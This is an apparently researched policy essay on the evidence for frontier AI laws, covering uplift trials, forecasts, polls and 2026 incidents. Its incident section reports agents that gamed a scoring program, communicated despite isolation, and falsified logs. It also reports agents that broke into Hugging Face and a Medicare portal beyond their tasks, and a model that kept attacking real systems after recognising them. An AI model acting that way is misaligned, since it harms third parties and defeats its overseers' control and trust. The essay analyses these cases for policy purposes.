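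The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a fundraising company raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

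AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

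This result is far from demonstrating harm. Raising money for a children's charity is not misuse, and the researchers paid participants for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A political campaign would have to get voters to read that much, probably more than once or shortly before an election. Even a successful campaign would be hard to fit into the US definitions of catastrophic risk, which cover deaths, injuries and property damage. The clearest positive result of the three therefore adds little support for a frontier statute.

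### Defences, access and marginal risk

Sceptics argue that tests overstate danger because real targets have defences. This was a very good objection to the cyber results in April, but it is weaker after Zero Energy, which had many of the protections that the earlier network lacked. The main remaining gap is the absence of human defenders, who would have many hours to notice a typical attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Attackers can choose their targets, so the number of poorly defended organisations matters more than whether the best-defended ones would survive.

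Some evidence also suggests that the skill carries over to real systems. AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to search for mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, and they found and fixed several. They already understood the system, which made the task easier than an outsider's attack would be. The exercise also shows that the same capability helps defenders, which tests of attacks alone don't measure.

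A second reason for doubt is that AISI tested these models without safeguards that the public versions have. A thief who stole a model could also remove its safeguards, as could anyone who downloaded a similarly capable open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and it found a smaller gap in later tests. It cautions that this does not predict when open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability. But if the gap stays close to that size, safeguards on the leading models will delay the spread of a capability by months.

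Marginal risk is harder to judge from these tests. The biology trial had a group without AI, and the persuasion study had human persuaders, so both measured what AI adds. AISI's cyber simulations had no such comparison and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Skilled people can presumably already break into some networks like Zero Energy, but an attempt may now cost a few hundred dollars and need no expert. The added risk would then come largely from a greater number of attacks, and a legislator who looked only for new kinds of attack would miss it.

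Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as unusually dangerous, but some sceptics note that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it does little to reduce concern, because it means that at least two companies had models with these abilities.

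### How quickly results go out of date

Advocates of early law reply that a reassuring result lasts only until the next model. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy would have concluded that the network was safe from AI, but GPT-6 Astra then solved it in every completed run. The biology trial was slow. It took four people more than a year to set up, and METR notes that companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

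An old null result leaves the question open, but a new trial would not necessarily find a large effect. Participants struggled partly because growing cells and handling samples take practice, and better answers from a model may not quickly make up for inexperience. Cyberattacks don't have this obstacle because the model can do all the work itself.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks in that set on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process, so the set could no longer measure how much better a new model was. The same thing happened with written tests in biology. While models scored below experts, a developer could use a low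 score to help rule out danger. A high score cannot do that, and the trial shows that it does not establish danger either.

Several other problems make models look less capable than they are. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Testers also have limited time and money, and an attacker with a larger budget or better tools might get the same model to do more. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

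### Developers as their own examiners

Outside researchers ran all three studies, so developers are not the only source of good evidence. But developers decide who has access to a model before release, and in their own tests they choose what to compare the model with and how to describe the results.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, examines whether the company's model Beam gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The sample was small and included one extreme result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift".

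The data do not support that much confidence. A small trial with an extreme result could easily miss a real effect, and a comparison between two models cannot by itself show that neither one helps. The choice of comparison model also matters. If every developer compares its new model with the latest one available, each can report a small marginal risk while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. Reflection deserves credit for publishing these limitations, and it says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. An outside examiner could still have insisted on a larger sample and a group that used only the internet.

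### Which duties this evidence can support

Laboratory evidence alone is enough to justify duties to test frontier models, report the results and let outsiders check them. The case for those duties is strong because the studies show that capabilities change quickly and that people learn something new from the tests. According to METR, the biology trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, so better testing can also weaken the case for stricter rules. The duty to test should continue after launch, because AISI got different results from two versions of the same model.

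The cyber results also come close to justifying a duty to protect the most capable models from theft. AISI tested the models without safeguards, as a thief would use them, and few people doubt that criminals would want such a model. The results are good evidence for requiring safeguards against misuse too, but a legislature would need further tests with the safeguards on to know which ones work.

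For biology, the trial does not justify an expensive permanent restriction. METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, since building them can take months. A legislature could turn this into an if-then commitment, requiring developers to have the safeguard ready and to use it if a new trial found a large effect. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. This plan depends on the company being able to tighten safeguards later, which it can do for a model it hosts but not for one whose weights are public. It is therefore reasonable to require stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes a model's weights.

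Officials with the power to keep a hosted model off the market would need more than a capability score. They would have to know whether the model can beat human defenders, how much it adds to what attackers can already do, and what defenders would lose without it. Better experiments could answer much of this before anyone was hurt, for example by having a security team defend the simulated network and comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't.

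In their persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may have a right to know that they are talking to a machine, but a legislature should not rely on labels to protect them from manipulation.

None of these experiments provides much evidence about whether people could control systems far more capable than today's. A ban on training such systems would have to rest on other evidence, including forecasts.

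## What expert forecasts and opinion polls show

Nobody can test an AI system that does not exist yet. Most of the numbers in public debate about the worst outcomes, such as people permanently losing control of AI, come from asking people what they expect.

One of these numbers spread widely in September 2026. After a colleague resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who works there on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed this one employee's estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", which had at most about four years left. Surveys are better evidence because they also include people who are not alarmed enough to post about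 the risk.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its best-known question, the group asks how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question sets no time limit on the outcome, and it also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

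AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The table also gives the year by which the researchers thought machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Researchers | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | 50% chance of machines outdoing people by |
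|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5%, for an "extremely bad" outcome | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | about 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double the median.

Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied in 2024, and those who did may differ from the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's progress. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through conferences and journals where those companies now publish less. The choice of sample can greatly affect the results. The audience at a public Harvard event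 on AI risk gave an average answer of about 50% to nearly the same question.

The wording of questions also affects the forecasts. In the 2024 survey, researchers put the 50% date for automating every occupation at 2098, 56 years after the date for machines outdoing people at every task. It is hard to see how both answers could be right. The extinction question seems less sensitive to wording. In 2023, a version limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%, while a version about humans failing to control AI had a median of 10%. The second version covers only one route to extinction, so it should not be more likely than all routes together, but the twofold difference is small compared with the 56-year gap. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that people underrate the surveys' methods because of misunderstandings.

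Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. The objection has some merit. Portfolio describes another study in which more than 4,000 researchers answered an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. But a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more often about something else. In the 2024 survey, 83% said AI spreading false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

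Researchers who take the risk seriously also disagree on what to do about it. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. They agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety. These answers predate the agent breaches of 2026. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is too small and the question too different to show that the breaches changed researchers' views.

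Extinction is also far more severe than the harms that frontier statutes target. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on harms closer to those, using a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five, including weapons and cyberattacks.

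Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss would meet that definition. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes the deaths over a hundred times worse than the loss. An expert could therefore give a high answer while thinking mainly of fraud or lost jobs. The drop from 18 risks to five is more useful to a legislature because it suggests that experts expect ordinary safeguards to help, though it does not show that a statute is the way to get them.

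### Experts and superforecasters

Because knowing a lot about AI does not make someone good at forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The 169 participants spent several months in 2022 making forecasts, which they debated in teams and could revise.

The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. The gap barely narrowed after the two groups were paid to debate for months, so they didn't disagree simply because they hadn't heard each other's reasons.

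In late spring 2026, the institute again asked experts, forecasters and the public about a catastrophe of that size. Bloomberg, in an analysis summarised by Insider.gr, called the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of. Bloomberg itself concluded that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

### Whether such probabilities mean anything

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory. AI has never caused an extinction and no comparable theory exists, so forecasters can rely only on personal judgement.

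A good track record would make that judgement more trustworthy, but one is very hard to build for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 separate disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The chance of that outcome was 37% if the first forecaster was right and 90% if the second was, so even 100 questions would hardly show who was better. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next year or two, where many of the events did happen.

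Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on democratic grounds that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a contested belief that reasonable people can reject, and they consider a probability that nobody can check to be such a belief. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint to Scripps News in September 2026, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they come to resemble religious arguments (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

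Khlaaf's standard is too strict for a probability, because a single outcome never disproves one. If a forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and it rains, the forecast may still have been good. It is fairer to demand that people who predict extinction spell out the steps that would lead to it, because evaluators can test some of them. For example, AISI has measured in simulations whether a model can take over a company's network, which was once a matter of speculation.

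Supporters of early law reply that legislators already act on expert judgement about rare events. In 1996, ten volcano specialists estimated the yearly chance of magma breaking into the nuclear waste store planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Their average was about one in 70 million, and Congress had that estimate among the evidence when it approved the site six years later. Legislatures can therefore use such estimates, but the specialists could work from the dates of old volcanoes nearby, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record.

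The other reply is that people who refuse to estimate the probability of harm still act on an implied estimate. A legislator who votes against a statute because the danger is unproven is acting as if its probability were too low to justify the statute. This is correct, so nobody can avoid making a judgement, but it is no reason to adopt a survey's median as that judgement.

How much the dispute matters depends on the law being proposed. An inexpensive duty to report test results could be worthwhile whether the superforecasters or the experts are right. A ban on training more powerful systems would certainly have large downsides, so an eightfold disagreement about the probability of extinction could decide whether legislators vote for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against using a survey to justify a ban, but much weaker against process regulation such as a reporting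 duty.

### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against results, and many forecasters have underestimated how fast AI improves. The participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted AI's scores on several benchmarks. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared these predictions with events in 2025, it found that superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

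AISI expected its Zero Energy network to defeat every model released in 2026, but two models solved it before the year ended. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date for machines outperforming people moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 13 of those years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between those two surveys.

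This record weakens a sceptic's appeal to the superforecasters' low numbers, since the more confident group was also more wrong about capabilities. But it does not show that the experts are right about extinction, because the benchmarks test only how capable AI becomes, and a forecast of catastrophe also depends on whether that capability leads to disaster. Alarmed people have sometimes been wrong about whether a capability would lead to disaster, as with GPT-2. The institute also found that people who did better on the near-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction.

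A legislature that plans to wait until experts see a capability coming may have less time to act than it expects.

### What the public wants

American opinion favors caution. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 (Interfax, *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*). In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

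The respondents rated each goal separately, so they never had to give one up for another. Public First came closer to asking about trade-offs in a poll for Politico. On 13–15 September 2026, it asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries whether AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because of its significant benefits. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% chose the pause and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that most people in several of the countries also accepted falling behind others if that made AI safer.

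Support for a pause passed 50% only in Britain, and by less than the poll's 2.2-point margin of error, although Digi24 describes the result as a majority. The interviews also took place within days of the resignation at Anthropic, when warnings of extinction were widely reported. The costs were vague, and respondents did not have to consider a higher price or a delayed medicine, so their answers show a general willingness to make sacrifices more than support for any particular law.

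In September 2025, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported YouGov findings that nearly four in five Britons supported creating an AI regulator. It also reported that 96% wanted audits of powerful systems, 90% wanted companies to need approval before training a frontier model, and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI. Three-quarters backed statutory powers for AISI.

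These figures are hard to reconcile if they all describe the whole public, because more people would then support the regulator's powers than support having a regulator. YouGov may have asked only supporters of a regulator about its powers, in which case the 90% for prior approval would be about 71% of the public, still a large majority. City AM did not give the question wording, sample or polling date. An earlier YouGov poll, from January 2025, found 87% support for making developers prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, paid for that poll and had an interest in how the question was phrased.

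In an exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues cite NBC for a figure of more than half, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for data centres. American networks have usually shared one exit poll, so these reports probably draw on the same data.

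The exit poll question combined two subjects that voters may see differently. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. A new member of Congress can fairly claim a mandate to deal with data centres. The exit poll is much weaker evidence that voters want audits of frontier models, and the AP-NORC and YouGov results are a better source on that question.

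### What a poll can justify

Polls can show that a law has public consent and that politicians risk little by supporting it. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about democracy, since a legislature that restricts a few companies with broad public support is not imposing a fringe belief on everyone. But their principle also protects people who disagree with the majority, and a developer could still ask for a better justification than public support.

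A poll cannot show that the danger is real. In the Public First survey, an average of 12% of people said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and presumably few of them had studied the question. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, by Broad and Metz, James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why they think flying is more dangerous than driving. The public is also more pessimistic than experts about AI in general. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of American AI experts, but only 17% of adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of people who work on AI and 10% of the public viewed its long-term effects favourably.

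Public support is most useful for choices that evidence cannot settle, such as how much economic growth a country would give up for a smaller chance of disaster. Voters are entitled to decide that, and they can decide better when pollsters tell them what a law would require and cost. The 2026 polls mostly left out this information.

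## What the incidents of 2026 show

By the autumn of 2026, legislators had evidence of what AI systems had already done, as well as forecasts and polls about what people expected from them. Between April and July, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training got into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, and several of the victims did not notice the intrusions.

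### The intrusion into Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers. OpenAI gave its account in a technical report in August. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied credentials, four private code repositories and some private data. They also changed code in one private repository, but the change never reached a released product. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both models ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, because the company wanted to measure their full ability.

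The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents exercises with no solution. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

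OpenAI missed several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. Staff took the server offline, and hacking evaluations resumed two days later.

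Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, while following up a separate alarm on its own network, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its agents. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. On 25 July it stopped training and running the research model.

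The outside investigation has limits that affect how far a legislator can rely on it. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact anything not already public, though they reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they disclosed. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the affair. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but the public has mostly OpenAI's account of how the company missed the warnings.

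### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian breach happened about three weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, but the public learned of it only in late September. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after the portal refused it some information. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

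OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed the records of billions of agent runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident's impact "low" and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

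The agency therefore learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it, and at least 29 more passed before the agency knew. A legal deadline of 72 hours from discovery, like the one in SB 1047, would have removed most of the second delay but would not have shortened the first. Cyprus Mail reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had detected nothing.

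OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Early official statements may have understated what the agent did. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that the agent's contact with three other public websites appeared "entirely normal". According to the later account, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

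### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a model broke into real systems, at three organisations in total.

The models were doing an exercise in which testers ask them to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions stated that there was no internet access. In fact there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm whose test environment it was using. The three models behaved quite differently once they came across real systems:

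- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, and then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
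- An internal research model broke into another company's application, concluded later that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic found the three cases on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so at least one victim had been unaware for at least about three months.

Anthropic calls the episode closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the research model's case well but fits Opus 4.7's much less. A correctly sealed test would have prevented the attack, but it would not have changed Opus 4.7's tendency to keep going after recognising a real company. The newest of the three models behaved best, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

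### Damage, delay and classification

In all three cases, agents did some harm by getting into systems without the owners' consent, but not the kind of harm that frontier laws target. The last column of the table therefore separates near misses, which could plausibly have led to something much worse, from test failures, where the main fault was in how people had set up the test.

| Case | Damage done | Who discovered it | Delay before notice | Did a law require the report? | Class |
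|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Commands run on 41 servers; loss of credentials, private code and some private data | Hugging Face found the intrusion, OpenAI traced it to its agents | 9 days to Hugging Face, 10 to the public and government | None known | Near miss |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Access to internal files and settings; no evidence of access to patient records | OpenAI | 83 days to the agency, 92 to the prime minister's office | No, by OpenAI's account | Near miss, though a distant one |
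| Anthropic's tests, from April | Loss of credentials, access to several hundred rows of data, hidden code on 15 systems | Anthropic | About 3–4 months to the victim in the earliest case; the public heard 3 days after the victims | None known | Test failure |

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notification was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). American state laws on reporting AI incidents apparently did not cover the other two cases.

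The Anthropic row could reasonably move up a class, because the booby-trapped software ran on whatever computers installed it, and Anthropic had no control over whose they were. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, states that the malfunction "directly caused" the unauthorised access. Software generates part of each entry, and the entries are not the OECD's official view. The Medicare case could as easily move down, because the portal held only statistics, and even a luckier or more determined agent would not have found patient records there.

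Nobody has reported a death or a loss near $1 billion in any of these cases, so none comes close to the statutory threshold for catastrophe.

### The incidents as the missing demonstration

Several US laws, however, define catastrophic *risk*. A legislator does not have to see 50 deaths to find that such a risk exists, and can ask whether the incidents make a disaster easier to foresee.

The incidents of 2026 matter mainly because they bear on two questions that laboratory tests usually leave open: whether a model would attack without an order, and whether the attack would get past real defences. At Hugging Face the answer to both was yes, at least for one research model with its safeguards off. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were not trying to hurt anyone. They were trying to get a passing score, and hundreds of them treated a third party's network as an acceptable place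 to look for one.

The intrusion also seems to meet Casado's test of marginal risk. He thought the internet had met it partly because worms were new, and an attack that hundreds of programs planned together, and that no person ordered, is arguably new as well.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and "might be the last one we get". The evidence supports the first claim much better than the second, which is a forecast about how later systems will behave.

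The weakest step in this argument is the one from intrusion to disaster. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That is reassuring about the agents' aims, but agents can still do damage by accident. On 4 July, a week before the intrusion, agents used one of OpenAI's internal servers so heavily that it stopped working, though they had not set out to disable it. The same accident in a hospital's network could be dangerous, but these cases don't show how likely an agent is to end up in one.

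### The incidents as ordinary security failures

A sceptic can accept every fact above and still see the incidents as familiar mistakes. OpenAI's staff had an alarm in June and let the evaluation continue. Anthropic did not check whether its tests were sealed off from the internet, and its models then got into systems through weak passwords and other basic flaws. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the Hugging Face affair as a case of missed warnings and poor monitoring. Software has also escaped its maker before, as the Morris worm did in 1988.

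The damage was also small beside what human criminals have done. Cyprus Mail compared the Medicare breach with other recent hacks in Australia. In 2022 the health insurer Medibank lost personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people. A cyberattack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, exposed the details of about 12.9 million and pushed the company into administration. Marles called the Medicare incident "relatively minor", and he was right by that comparison.

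OpenAI and Anthropic add that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked this behaviour. Even if the companies' own assessments are correct, they are only partly reassuring, because the companies had turned the safeguards off for tests of their most capable models. A statute that applied only when a developer released a model would have done nothing about the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that carried out most of it.

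The sceptics' strongest claim is that the companies found, published and fixed the problems without being forced to. This is true of Anthropic and largely true of the Medicare case. In the Hugging Face case, the victim found the intruder before OpenAI did. OpenAI's later alarm concerned its own network, so it might have traced the attack without Hugging Face's announcement. The incident then prompted both OpenAI and Anthropic to begin the searches that turned up the other cases. Voluntary discovery worked in the summer of 2026 partly because Hugging Face's security was good enough to detect the intruder.

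The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because poor containment explains how the agents got out but not why hundreds of them joined an attack once they could. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Legislators who think better security would have prevented the incident have a reason to require it, while those who think the models' behaviour is the deeper problem need to know what the models would have done with more time or in a more sensitive network.

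According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether the agents would have gone on to more serious acts, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes deal with the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Without one, calling the Hugging Face intrusion a near miss rests on a judgement about what might have happened, and people with different views of AI will judge it differently.

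### What a count of disclosures can establish

OpenAI disclosed six further incidents on 16 September and announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Ten days later, ABC News published *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). By then the company had alerted dozens of organisations whose sites its agents might have misused, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's. The government data involved was public, but some agents had tried to get past the sites' protections, and OpenAI said they had republished material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere, which it had not intended.

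A list like this gives a minimum count of such events and establishes that they have happened at more than one developer. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

The list cannot show that incidents are becoming more common. Most of the known cases date from April to July, and the public learned of them between July and September because two companies had started looking for them. A chart by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise in late summer. A chart by date of occurrence would place most cases earlier, but it would still omit any that nobody has found.

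Published incident counts can't be used to rank companies by safety, because they also depend on how thoroughly each company searches its records. A developer that never searches can truthfully report that it found none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer has had ten incidents and finds nine, while another has had fifty and finds five. If both publish everything they find, the first looks almost twice as dangerous as the second, even though it had a fifth as many incidents.

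A rate would be more useful than a count, and Anthropic reported enough to calculate one. It found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Even at that rate, a developer that carries out enough runs could have many incidents. The figure covers only hacking tests in which the model could have reached the internet, so it is no guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's search covered billions of evaluation and training runs of many kinds, so a rate based on that total could not be fairly compared with Anthropic's.

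There is no settled definition of a single incident. About 700 agents took part at Hugging Face, and everyone counts that as one incident. Anthropic also grouped four runs against the same company into one. Gândul counts at least 53 incidents in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere, but another writer could count those as one incident with 53 images. A statute that required incident reports would have to define what counts as one incident before anyone could total them.

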